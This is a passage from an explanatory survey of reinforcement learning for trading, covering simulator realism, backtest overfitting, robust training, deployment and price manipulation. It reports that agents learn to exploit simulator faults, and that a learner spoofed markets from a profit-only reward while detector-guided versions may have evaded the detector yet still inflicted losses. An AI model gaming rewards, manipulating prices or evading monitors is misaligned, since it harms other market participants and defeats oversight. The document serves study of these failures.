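Rare events are missing from many simulators because nothing in the model can cause them. Noble and colleagues ran their basic model for 1,000 simulated trading hours and compared its five-minute price changes with Pfizer's. The distributions matched closely for changes of up to five cents, but larger changes were too rare in the simulation. The model includes no news, and its probabilities are averages over two years, so every simulated day is much like the last. An agent trained in it while holding 10,000 shares would have little experience of losing more than about $500 in five minutes.

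Vyetrenko and colleagues note that the prices of different assets can move together in a crisis even if they are only weakly correlated at other times. A portfolio agent trained in a simulator that keeps these correlations constant learns to rely on diversification even in a crisis, when it is least likely to work.

### Why an optimiser finds the faults

Suppose a designer tests 100 policies that would all earn nothing in a real market. The simulator's profit estimate for each one is off by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1,000. The best-looking policy will then appear to earn about $2,500. The estimates are right on average, but the designer has picked the policy with the largest upward error.

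Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more harmful because it trains the agent to exploit them. If the agent finds a fault by chance and receives a high reward, training makes the action that triggered the fault more likely. Training also raises the estimated value of the steps that led there, so the agent learns to create the conditions for the fault. This happens even if the agent has no information that it is in a simulator, since a fault and a real opportunity produce the same reward. More data usually reduces overfitting to past prices, but more simulated data from the same faulty rules only gives the agent more practice at exploiting them.

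An agent can exploit a fault in the simulator only if it can cause the fault, predict it, or position itself to benefit from it. Otherwise the fault just adds noise to the reward.

Amrouni and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on the ready-made execution task in ABIDES-Gym, where a reward of zero means that the agent bought at the starting price on average. The reward rose towards zero during training, as intended, but occasionally spiked above it. They attribute the spikes to rare unrealistic behaviour of the synthetic market, but do not say what that behaviour was or whether the agent had learned to profit from it.

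A simple check would be to run a fixed policy, such as TWAP, on the same simulated days. If both policies had spikes equally often, the agent was probably just lucky. If the trained agent had more spikes, and the number grew with training, it had probably learned to exploit the fault. It might, for instance, delay its purchases until a sudden price collapse. Such collapses almost never happen on a real exchange, so the agent could reach the deadline there with most of the order unfilled.

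### How researchers test realism

The usual test compares statistics from the simulated market with "stylised facts", which are patterns found in many real markets. Vyetrenko and colleagues compiled a list of them. Several concern returns, the relative price changes over a fixed period, including these three:

- **Heavy tails:** Very large returns are more common than a normal distribution predicts, especially over short periods.
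- **Volatility clustering:** Large price changes tend to follow other large changes, in either direction. The correlation between squared returns at different times stays positive for several days.
- **Slow decay:** The correlation between the absolute sizes of two returns falls slowly as the time *τ* between them grows, roughly in proportion to *τ*^(−*β*), with *β* between 0.2 and 0.4. With *β* = 0.3, a gap ten times as long only halves the correlation.

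Beyond about 20 minutes, past returns are almost no help in predicting whether the next one will be positive or negative.

Order-book metrics cover the spread, the number and size of orders, the time between them, how long they wait, and how activity varies during the day. Vyetrenko and colleagues compared two ABIDES markets with real data. One contained 100 zero-intelligence traders. The other had 50 of them, along with 24 momentum traders, a market maker, and 25 traders that estimated from recent orders which prices were likely to be accepted. The mixed market was closer to real data overall, with these results:

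| Statistic | Real data | Mixed ABIDES market |
|---|---|---|
| Tails of the return distribution | Heavy | Heavy |
| Correlation of squared returns | Falls over time | Falls over time |
| Correlation of successive returns | Concentrated near zero | No such concentration |
| Trading during the day | Busiest at the open and close | Quietest at the open and close |
| Time between orders | Follows a Weibull distribution | Too many gaps close to zero |

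Vyetrenko and colleagues also cite studies in which traders with no strategy reproduced heavy tails and slow decay. A simulator can therefore pass these tests even if its traders cannot respond sensibly to others.

*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) made comparisons with real data more precise for generative order-book models. It measures how far the distribution of each statistic differs from real data, and repeats this for later and later parts of a generated sequence. It tested five models on Alphabet and Intel shares, though one failed on Intel. Errors grew over the sequence in every model because each new order builds on earlier mistakes.

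They also trained a neural network to tell real order books from generated ones. On Alphabet shares, the network scored 0.83 against the best model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Finally, they compared how real and generated prices changed on average after a single event, such as a market order or a cancellation. The best model's curves were close to the real ones, at an average distance of 2.45, while another model's were 126 away.

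### The response to a new trader

All these statistics describe the market without the agent in it. Historical replay matches them perfectly because it uses real data, but the recorded orders do not change in response to the agent's. Karpe and colleagues acknowledged that testing their simulator's realism with a single learning agent amounted to testing the historical data they had fed into it.

Institutions split large orders into many small ones, so one purchase is often followed by more from the same buyer. The average price rise after a real purchase therefore combines the market's reaction to that purchase with the effect of the later ones. A new trader who buys once and stops should cause a smaller rise than this average.

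To measure the response directly, researchers have to add orders that were not in the data. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with five generative models and five NASDAQ stocks. They sent 100 small market buy orders in a row, which made up a tenth of all market orders during that time. They repeated the test with sell orders and took half the difference between the two price changes to cancel out any general drift in the model's prices. They also ran each test with the added orders hidden from the model. These orders still used up shares in the book, but the model generated its next orders as if they had never arrived. The difference between the hidden and visible runs shows how much of the impact comes from the simulated traders' reactions.

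Historical replay showed no impact from the added orders, as expected, but all five generative models reacted to them. In every combination of model and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the model had the added orders in its input as when it did not, even though the models had been trained only to predict the next piece of order data.

The reaction was wrong in both size and shape, though. Real markets roughly follow the square-root law, in which impact grows as order size to the power of 0.5, but the models' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. With an exponent of 0.9, an order four times as large has about 3.5 times the impact, instead of twice. The impact was also 4 to 17 times too large for the quantity traded in AMD shares, and even further off for Electronic Arts, the only stock not in the training data.

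In real markets, the price impact of a large order falls to about two-thirds of its peak fairly soon after the order and to about half later on. In four of the five models, AMD's price instead kept moving in the direction of the order after the last trade. It fell back in the fifth, but that model's prices drifted downwards even without added orders. An execution agent trained in these markets would learn that trading is far more expensive than it really is, and that waiting for the price to recover is pointless. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet suitable for training execution agents.

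The researchers suspect that the models have too little memory. One large AMD order spans about 40,000 messages, but most of the models work with only 500 at a time, so the price from before the order drops out of their input long before the order ends. Two models with room for 4,000 messages did no better, but that covers only about a tenth of the order, so the explanation remains untested.

The benchmark also shows that a simulator can produce data with realistic statistics without responding realistically. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked the simulators by how closely their data resembled real data, and again by how close their exponents were to 0.5. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 for Alphabet but −0.71 for Microsoft, where simulators with more realistic data tended to respond less accurately.

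These results come from one month of data and one rate of trading. MarS was not among the models tested. Its creators found a square-root pattern, but Nigmatulin and colleagues point out that this earlier test did not separate the reactions of other traders from the mechanical effect of using up orders. The benchmark sends only orders that trade immediately, so it does not test whether a model responds correctly to a market maker that posts and cancels quotes.

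## Testing a trained agent and moving it to a live market

No simulator responds exactly like a real market, so developers also test a trained agent on past data it has not seen. Such a backtest can mislead even when its prices and costs are realistic, because developers usually test several agents and one may do well by chance.

### The best of many agents

Most of these tests report an annual Sharpe ratio. An agent without skill has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year has a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly one such agent in six will score above 1 by luck. If a developer trains 100 of these agents with different settings and keeps the best, its measured ratio will be about 2.5 on average, compared with a long-run ratio of around 0.4 for the US stock market.

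A longer test leaves less room for luck, which shrinks with the square root of the number of years.

| Agents tried, none with skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Agents trained on the same data tend to make similar trades, so 100 of them count as fewer than 100 independent attempts. But every discarded reward function, network size and training run also counts as an attempt. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proved in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce high simulated performance. They add that analysts rarely report how many attempts they made. In Mathematical Investor's *The rise of quantitative investing*, they complain that even academic finance journals often publish backtests without requiring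 this figure.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It estimates how confident an investor can be that the chosen agent beats the best result expected from luck:

DSR = *Φ*[(*S* − *S*₀)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃*S* + (*g*₄ − 1)*S*²/4)]

Here *S* is the agent's daily Sharpe ratio, *T* is the number of days, and *Φ* converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The benchmark *S*₀ is the highest ratio expected among agents without skill. It depends on the number of independent trials and how much their ratios vary, both of which CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, lists as inputs to the method. *g*₃ and *g*₄ measure the skewness of the returns and the heaviness of their tails. The formula includes them because a short record can look better than it is when large losses are rare.

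Suppose the best of 100 agents has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 after 252 trading days, with normally distributed returns. If it were the only agent tested, the formula would give a confidence above 0.99. With *S*₀ set to the daily equivalent of 2.5, the confidence is 0.69. The agent would need an annual ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95. Harvey (2013) proposed a similar "haircut" for reported Sharpe ratios. Neither correction works if the developer undercounts the attempts.

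The probability of backtest overfitting estimates how often the agent that performs best in one part of the data ranks in the bottom half in the rest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to learning agents. They divided the training period into blocks, trained agents on different combinations of blocks, and recorded the agents' returns on the blocks left out. They repeated this for each group of settings, which gave a table of returns with one column per group.

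The developer then cuts the table into, say, four periods, which gives six ways to choose two of them. For each choice, the developer finds the settings that did best in those two periods and looks up their rank in the other two. If they rank in the bottom half there, for example fourth from the bottom out of ten, they count as overfitted. If this happens for four of the six choices, the estimated probability of overfitting is 67 per cent. Settings that differ only by luck would give about 50 per cent. Gort and colleagues reject an agent if the probability reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

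In a test on ten cryptocurrencies, the less overfitted agents earned more than the more overfitted ones, an equally weighted portfolio and a market index. The test ran only from 1 May to 27 June 2022, and the market crashed twice in that time. The trading setup also had a handwritten rule that sold everything when a volatility index passed a threshold. This rule may explain part of the lead over the market index, so the comparison between agents is more informative. A low probability of overfitting does not guarantee a profit, since the same settings can rank first on every split of the data and still lose money.

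### Random seeds and leaked data

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different agents, because the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions are random. Developers control this randomness with a number called a seed. In *TradeMaster*, Sun, Qin and colleagues compared eight algorithms on portfolios of 29 large US stocks, with five seeds in each of three test years. TD3 had the highest average return, 57.15 per cent, just ahead of DDPG at 56.95. But TD3 ranked first in only about a quarter of the runs, so a study with one seed could easily have found a different algorithm to be best.

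Averaging over seeds still leaves some luck in the result, because all five agents trade through the same year. If technology shares rise that year, every agent that favours them looks skilful. Running more seeds gives a better estimate of how reliable training is, but testing how the policy performs in different markets requires more test periods.

A test is also invalid if the agent receives information from the future. Sun and colleagues rescaled each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, calculating both separately for the training, validation and test data. The scaled inputs on the first day of the test year therefore depend on the rest of that year. For example, if an indicator starts the year at 100 and averages 120, the agent receives a negative number in January, which reveals that the indicator will mostly be higher later. The effect on their results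 is unknown. Using the training data's average and standard deviation for all three periods would have avoided the problem.

Researchers can also leak information themselves. Gort and colleagues warn that many go back and forth between training and testing. Each time they change the agent after a disappointing test, the test data influence its design, even if the agent never trains on them. Another common leak is choosing today's index members for a test that starts ten years ago, because this excludes companies that have since collapsed.

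The simplest defence is to train on early data, choose the settings on later data, and test once on the latest. Gort and colleagues point out that this test covers only one market situation, which may be unusually favourable. Shuffling the periods gives more tests, but neighbouring periods are correlated, so training data from just after a test period can contain information about it. Developers can reduce this leak by discarding the data around each boundary between training and test data.

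### Training for an uncertain market

Domain randomisation is a method from robotics in which the simulator's settings change from one episode to the next. For trading, a designer might vary the volatility, the delay before an order arrives, or the size of the price impact, hoping that the real market falls within the simulated range.

What the agent learns depends on what it can observe. In the earlier price equation, temporary impact costs *ηn*/*τ* per share. Suppose *η* varies between 1.2 and 3.6 millionths, with an average of 2.4. The expected cost is proportional to *η*, so an agent that only minimises expected cost and cannot detect the current value learns the same policy as if *η* were always 2.4. If its state includes the price it paid, it can work out *η* from its first purchase and adjust its later ones. Randomisation therefore helps most when the agent has a memory of its own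 trades. However, varying *η* cannot teach the agent about features the simulator leaves out, such as queues.

Robust training prepares the agent for the worst case within a set of possible markets. Ordinary training values an action by the average value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities in the training data. Robust training shifts these probabilities, within limits, in whatever way hurts the agent most. The value of an action becomes

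*r* + *γ*[Σ *P*₀(*s*′)*v*(*s*′) + min Σ *u*(*s*′)*v*(*s*′)]

where *r* is the reward, *P*₀ the probabilities in the training data, *v* the values of the next states, and *u* the change in probabilities. The minimum is over all the changes in the set, and each must add up to zero.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) argue that the usual uncertainty sets include implausible changes. Suppose the price has a 30 per cent chance of falling, a 40 per cent chance of staying the same and a 30 per cent chance of rising. A purchase might shift ten percentage points of probability from a fall to a rise, a change of (−0.1, 0, +0.1). A symmetric set that includes this change must also include its opposite, (+0.1, 0, −0.1), in which buying makes the price more likely to fall.

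Their alternative is an elliptic set. The designer chooses several points *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, which mathematicians call foci, and the set contains every change whose distances to them add up to no more than a limit *β*:

Σ ‖*u* − *u*ₙ‖ ≤ *β*

In the example, the foci could be no change and the full upward shift. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences and *β* is 0.24, an upward shift of half the size belongs to the set because its distances to the two foci add up to 0.2, while the downward shift is excluded because its distances add up to 0.6.

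Suppose the agent has just bought shares, and the three possible next states, ordered from lowest price to highest, are worth 6, 8 and 10. The symmetric set lowers the expected value by 0.4, because its worst case is that the purchase pushes the price down. The elliptic set lowers it by only 0.04. If the agent still has shares to buy, a price rise is the bad outcome, so suppose the values are 10, 8 and 6 instead. The symmetric set then lowers the expected value by 0.4 and the elliptic set by 0.44, so the elliptic set still penalises the agent for driving up the price.

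Ma and Huang trained agents on a year of historical prices without impact and tested them on six months in 2022 with simulated impact. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| Asset | Momentum rule | Ordinary agent | Symmetric set | Elliptic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | −0.95 | 1.74 | −0.28 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft | 1.10 | −1.75 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
| SPY | 1.69 | −1.64 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

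Ma and Huang describe their method as consistently the best, but the simple momentum rule did slightly better on SPY. Over six months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the differences between the elliptic set and the momentum rule on Microsoft and SPY are too small to distinguish from luck. Even the gap of about 3 between the elliptic set and the ordinary agent on those two assets is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, if the two results are independent.

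A second experiment tested whether the gain grows with trade size. Ma and Huang ran each portfolio with and without simulated impact, and divided the difference in final value by the initial cash. At low volumes, the ordinary and robust agents performed similarly. As volume rose, the difference grew sharply for the ordinary agent but stayed small for the robust one, even at a volume of about 200 million. The method should produce this pattern, but an agent that simply trades less would also show a small difference, so turnover figures would help explain the result. The simulated impact came from a reconstruction based on a short period of real orders, and the robust agent has not yet been tested in a live market.

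### A market made of imitators

Developers can also train a simulator's background traders on data. Zhang and Yu, in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (2026), divided minute-by-minute prices of a NASDAQ 100 fund into rising, falling and sideways periods. They used later prices to label moments to buy or sell, and trained ten agents to copy these labels, each on a different period. Another network learned to combine the ten agents' actions into the next price change. During training, the final agent's orders were added to those of the ten imitators, so its trades could affect the price.

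The table gives average returns over 12 test periods excluded from training. "Ordinary agent" means one trained on recorded prices, and "imitator" means one trained only to copy the labels.

| Market | New agent | Buy and hold | Ordinary agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 12.24% | 18.64% | 18.64% | 0.91% |
| Falling | −6.63% | −14.19% | −14.19% | −1.25% |
| Sideways | 0.32% | −1.56% | −1.55% | −1.57% |
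| All 12 periods | 1.98% | 0.96% | 0.97% | −0.64% |

The ordinary agent had in effect learned to buy and hold, so it was a weak baseline. The new agent roughly halved the average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a previous peak), from 9.11 to 4.97 per cent. An investor with half the money in the fund and half in cash would have had a similar drawdown, about 4.6 per cent, and earned about 0.5 per cent on average. The agent's advantage over that investor is roughly 1.5 percentage points per period, which could be luck, since there were only 12 periods. Zhang and Yu also claim that their agent had the best risk-adjusted return, but the imitator had a higher Sharpe ratio.

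The simulated market may be less varied than Zhang and Yu suggest. On one stretch of unseen data, the ten imitators' returns ranged only from −0.009 to 0.008 per cent, and one imitator never traded. The market also has no order book. More importantly, the network that sets the price learned from historical data that did not include an extra trader, so its reaction to one is a guess. The generative models that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested have the same problem.

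### Learning from records of real trades

A bank that has executed client orders for years has logs of what its traders observed, what they did and what happened next. An agent can learn from these logs without a simulator, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The logs include the real market's reaction to the bank's own orders, which an agent cannot pick out from ordinary price records.

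An agent trained on logs of past trades cannot try actions that the traders didn't take. If they never sold more than 1,000 shares at once, the agent has to guess the value of selling 5,000, and Q-learning tends to choose the action whose value it overestimates most. Offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits how much it can improve. The logs can also be misleading about cause and effect, because if traders bought quickly whenever they expected a rise, fast buying will appear to cause higher prices.

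A developer can estimate how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to records in which the traders acted as the new policy would. Suppose the traders chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first 90 per cent of the time. Each step where the traders chose the first action multiplies a record's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each other step multiplies it by 0.2. After ten steps, a record containing only the first action has a weight of 357, but only one record in 1,024 is like this. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few records, especially in longer tasks.

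The imitator in Zhang and Yu's study is a related case, since it learned entirely from labelled historical data. It lost little in falling markets but earned almost nothing in rising ones. Its labels came from a rule with perfect hindsight rather than from real traders, so the result is weak evidence of what a bank could learn from its own logs.

### Learning after deployment

A policy can also fail because the market changes. Fernández Vicente tested this in ABIDES by varying the number of learning market makers competing with the agent. The number went from zero to five, one, seven, one, seven, five and back to zero, with 50 two-hour sessions at each stage. The score was mostly profit, with a small weight on inventory control, and each reported score is an average over five seeds.

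| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, trained without competitors | 3,240 |
| Continued training, learning rate 0.1 | 1,923 |
| Continued training, learning rate 0.05 | 3,432 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, best setting | 3,823 |
| Random switching between four policies, in blocks | 4,170 |
| Policy library, best setting | 4,747 |
| The best policy for each stage, chosen in advance | 5,254 |

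With the higher learning rate, continued training made the agent worse than if it had stopped learning. The new experience overwrote what the network had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation reduces this by adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier training:

Σ (*λ*/2)*F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

where *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ* its old value, *F*ᵢ its estimated importance and *λ* the strength of the penalty. It worked well with *λ* = 1, but with 0.5 or 10 the score was close to that of the fixed policy. In a live market, a developer would have to choose *λ* before seeing these results.

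The policy library contained four agents, trained against zero, one, five and seven competitors. The program regularly gave each agent a short trial, then divided the trading time between them according to their record, with older trials counting for less. Switching between the agents at random achieved more than half of the library's gain over the fixed policy, so much of the benefit came from having several policies. The test also favoured the library because every stage matched a market in which one of its agents had trained, whereas a real market can change in ways that none of them encountered in training.

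Exploration can again hurt performance when an agent keeps learning after deployment. In another version of the test, the agent explored at random for 30 sessions after each change. Its average score with elastic weight consolidation fell from 3,823 to 1,421, and its performance did not improve substantially in the later sessions.

### Real losses as feedback

*OOM-RL* (Liu and Chen, 2026), short for "out of money" reinforcement learning, proposes using real trading losses as the training signal. In its system, language models write and revise the code of a strategy for trading Chinese shares. The reward formula subtracts trading costs and imposes a large penalty if the account loses 20 per cent of its starting capital.

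Despite its name, the system does not do reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because losses never changed the language models' weights. When the account did badly, a person diagnosed the problem and instructed the models to change the code. People also made the most important change, from daily to weekly trading, after discussing the losses with a language model. They could veto any transaction.

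The study followed one account for 402 trading days, from July 2024 to February 2026, without a control group. The strategy changed during that time, so the results don't come from a single system. Liu and Chen highlight the last 94 days, when the annualized Sharpe ratio was 2.06. Over such a short period, the ratio has a standard error of about 1.6. The estimated return beyond what market movements explain was large, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.094).

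Over the whole study, the account gained 30.09 per cent, while a separate passive mix of cash, shares, bonds and gold gained 39.82 per cent. Liu and Chen present the passive mix only as informal context and do not claim a lasting advantage. They also withhold the brokerage records, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

The early failure is the more useful result. In simulation, the daily strategy looked very profitable, with an annual turnover of 6,700 per cent. In live trading, each purchase or sale cost about 0.08 per cent, and over the first 73 days the account gained little while the market rose strongly. Liu and Chen blame trading costs, but their figures suggest that costs were only part of the problem. At that turnover, costs would be about 5 per cent a year, or 11 per cent if each unit of turnover includes both a purchase and a sale, while the account trailed the market by an annualised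 37 percentage points. Its choice of shares, or its limited exposure to the rally, must have mattered more.

The study documents one strategy that failed when it moved from simulation to live trading, and a later recovery with several possible causes. It therefore provides no evidence that financial losses train a better trading agent.

### From paper trading to real money

Developers can limit the damage from a bad agent by introducing it in stages. Zhang and Yu list several months of paper trading as a future step for their agent, followed by live use with position limits, monitoring and a way to shut it down.

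In **paper trading**, the agent receives live prices, but its orders are not sent to the market. Future data cannot leak into the test because those data do not exist yet. Paper trading also exposes broken data feeds and programs that run too slowly. But the software still has to estimate whether each limit order would have filled, and the simulated orders have no effect on prices. A paper-trading account can therefore show the same false profits as a simulator that fills orders too easily.

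In **shadow mode**, the agent runs alongside the live trading system and records what it would have done. A bank can compare the two on actual client orders and investigate any strange choices before they cost money. The comparison soon becomes hypothetical, though. If the agent would have sold 2,000 shares and the live system sold 500, their inventories differ from then on, and later prices reflect the smaller sale.

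Trading live with **small capital** lets the developer measure the agent's actual fees, fills and delays, but doesn't show how it will perform at full size. Suppose a strategy earns 5 basis points per trade before price impact, and impact costs 1 basis point in the pilot. If the full orders are 100 times as large, the square-root law predicts an impact of 10 basis points, which would turn the pilot's profit of 4 basis points into a loss of 5. Larger orders are also more likely to attract traders who try to exploit the agent.

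Live testing is also limited by time. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 must run for about four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. By then, the market may have changed, and the developer will probably have replaced the agent. A three-month pilot can catch serious faults but cannot establish that a directional strategy is profitable. An execution agent is easier to test because it can complete many separate orders in a day.

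### What is known from live use

The best-known live systems handle optimal execution. JPMorgan introduced LOXM for European share orders in 2017. The bank said the program had learned from many real and simulated trades and got better prices than its benchmark in trials. In 2020, RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning developed with the bank's research institute, Borealis AI. Aiden's first version aimed to match or beat the volume-weighted average market price over the trading period. RBC says Aiden adapts to changing conditions and reduces trading costs.

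These accounts are good evidence that banks have used learning agents for real orders, but much weaker evidence that the agents trade better than ordinary programs, because the claims come from companies that sell the service. A bank can choose the benchmark, the period and the orders it reports. If it sends the easier orders to the agent, the agent will look cheaper even if it has no advantage. The public descriptions also don't show how much the agent still learns after deployment, or how many of its decisions come from fixed rules around it.

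Almost no independent measurements of live agents are public, and academic work adds little. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a gap between research and real deployment, and note that firms have little reason to share the code of a profitable method, since it may stop working once others use it. Firms also rarely announce agents they abandoned, so successes are overrepresented in the public record. Liu and Chen report live results, including bad ones, but they measured their own system, which was not a trained reinforcement learning agent.

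Such a measurement would be fairly simple for execution. A bank could assign each suitable order at random to the learning agent or to its existing program, and let an outside party compare the costs. The test would need many orders, because prices move for reasons unrelated to either program. If the cost per order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points and the agent saves 1 basis point on average, the bank would need about 39,000 orders in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is feasible for a large broker but not for a university researcher with a small trading account.

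## Agents that learn to manipulate prices

Tests of profit or trading cost don't show how an agent earned its money. An agent can profit by misleading other traders or distorting prices, and a reward based only on money counts this profit like any other.

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they are filled. Suppose a trader owns shares and the best bid is $100.00. The trader places large buy orders at $99.99 and $99.98, which everyone can see but which are unlikely to be filled. Other traders take them as a sign of demand and raise their bids to $100.03. The spoofer sells at that price and cancels the large orders. US commodities law defines the offence by the intent to cancel, and that definition is hard to apply to a program that nobody told to spoof.

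Recorded orders do not react to fake ones, so the experiments use simulated traders that respond to the order book, or formulas that describe how prices and orders respond.

### An agent that was never told to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, used the ABIDES simulator to build a market of 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 order-book-imbalance traders. Only the imbalance traders trade on the quantities waiting in the book, so fake orders can directly mislead only them. Byrd used a hand-coded spoofing program to confirm that the market could be spoofed. The imbalance traders lost money to it, and lost more as the fake orders grew, up to a limit. The other two groups gained slightly, presumably because the imbalance traders normally profit at their expense.

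Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with a Q-learning agent. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had unfilled orders, and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its unfilled orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. No single action is spoofing, but an agent has spoofed if it buys shares, places large bids below the market, keeps moving them, then sells the shares and cancels the bids.

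Each agent trained for 10 simulated days and traded for another 10, and Byrd repeated this ten times. The table gives average daily profits in dollars, apparently per trader, because on that reading gains and losses across the market add up to almost zero. The detector score, explained below, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means spoofing.

| Experimental trader | Detector score | Its own profit | Fastest imbalance trader | Other imbalance traders |
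|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 |
| Handwritten spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 |
| Learner with adjusted action choice | 0.043 | 21,871 | −12,070 | −83,964 |
| Learner with adjusted reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −10,882 | −86,130 |

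The restricted learner could not cancel orders or place bids below the market, so it had no way to spoof. The unrestricted learner had all six actions and earned about 150 times as much. The table shows its profit with waiting orders of 2,500 shares and its average detector score over all the sizes tested. It earned more with smaller orders, up to $120,997 a day at 1,500 shares.

The unrestricted learner's high score and the imbalance traders' losses are good evidence that it learned to spoof from a reward based only on money. The strategy was fairly easy to find, though. The agent had six actions, Byrd had already shown that a fixed policy could spoof with them, and the size of the waiting orders was set in advance. The agent was also much closer to the exchange than the imbalance traders, so its messages arrived in 33 nanoseconds while theirs took at least 21 microseconds.

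### Guidance from a detector

Byrd's detector is a neural network that examines a trader's last 20 order messages. Byrd trained it on data from the handwritten spoofer and the ordinary traders, about 2.6 million sequences in all, of which 3.2 per cent were spoofing. The final version's only inputs are whether each message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. It raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing on the 20 per cent of the data held back for testing.

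One group of agents trained with a reward that shrinks when the detector score is high. If the agent closes a position at a profit *r*, it receives

*r*′ = *r*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is the detector score. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as only $100. For the other group, Byrd left the reward alone and adjusted how the agent chose its actions. The detector scores the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the probability of choosing the action is proportional to

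*e*^(*Q*(1 − *D*))

where *Q* is the action's estimated value.

Both groups earned about $20,000 to $22,000 a day with low detector scores, and Byrd concludes that they made good profits without learning to spoof. The other traders' losses make that conclusion hard to accept. Most of the imbalance traders still lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day each, roughly 50 times as much as under the honest policy. The fastest imbalance trader went from a gain of about $2,000 to a loss of more than $10,000. The guided agents collected less than 3 per cent of the imbalance traders' combined losses, and nearly all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders.

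The guided agents may have found an honest way to profit from waiting orders, which neither the honest policy nor the restricted learner could place. Or they may have misled the same traders in another way that the detector did not recognise. Byrd does not report which orders they sent, so the question remains open, but the size of the losses suggests the second explanation.

The detector's design would make it easy to evade. It was almost as accurate when it used only whether each message placed or cancelled an order, which suggests that its examples of spoofing were very uniform. It also ignores the size of orders, although larger fake orders did more damage. An agent with a low score does not follow the handwritten pattern, but its behaviour may still be harmful. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

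The formulas have two weaknesses. The adjusted reward never turns a profit into a loss, so a spoofing profit of $60,000 with a detector score of 0.9 still counts as $6,000, about 15 times what the restricted learner earned in a day. The adjusted choice of actions can give a suspicious action more weight if its estimated value is negative. For an action with an estimated value of −2 and a score of 0.9, the formula raises the value to −0.2 and makes the weight about six times as large. Subtracting a penalty for a high score would avoid both problems.

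A developer could also measure the harm directly by running the same simulated day with and without the agent's waiting orders and comparing the other traders' results.

### Profit from price impact alone

Dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades that starts and ends with no inventory and has a positive expected profit purely because of the trader's own price impact. It requires only a suitable relationship between trades and prices, whereas spoofing works only if someone reacts to the fake orders.

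Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent can find such trades. They changed the permanent impact in the Almgren–Chriss model from a straight line to a concave curve, so a trade twice as large has less than twice the impact. If the agent trades a quantity *v*ₜ in step *t*, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, the market price follows

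*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *θ* sign(*v*ₜ)|*v*ₜ|^*δ* + *σξ*ₜ

and the agent trades at *S*ₜ₋₁ + *κv*ₜ. Here *θ* and *κ* set the permanent and temporary impact, *σξ*ₜ is a random price movement, and sign(*v*ₜ) is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. The exponent *δ* determines the shape of the curve. Tsaknaki and colleagues set *θ* = 0.0001, *κ* = 0.0003 and *δ* = 0.1, with 21 trading steps.

Suppose the agent buys 0.1 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 2.0 units in the last step. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.00008, so the price rises by 0.00159 in total. The agent pays 0.00157 more for the units than they would have cost at the starting price. The large sale lowers the agent's selling price by 0.0006 per unit, but it still brings in 0.00198 more than it would have at the starting price. The expected profit is about 0.0004.

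In the standard linear model (*δ* = 1), each small purchase raises the price by only 0.00001. The purchases cost 0.00025 more than they would at the starting price and the sale brings in 0.0008 less, so the expected loss is about 0.0011.

The strategy works with the smaller exponent because splitting the purchases multiplies their impact. A purchase of 0.1 moves the price 74 per cent as far as a purchase of 2.0 would, so 20 small ones move it almost 15 times as far. In the linear model, splitting the purchases has no such effect, and the expected cash from any round trip simplifies to

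(*θ*/2 − *κ*) Σ *v*ₜ²

This is negative whenever *κ* is greater than *θ*/2. With these parameters, *κ* is six times *θ*/2, so every round trip loses money on average.

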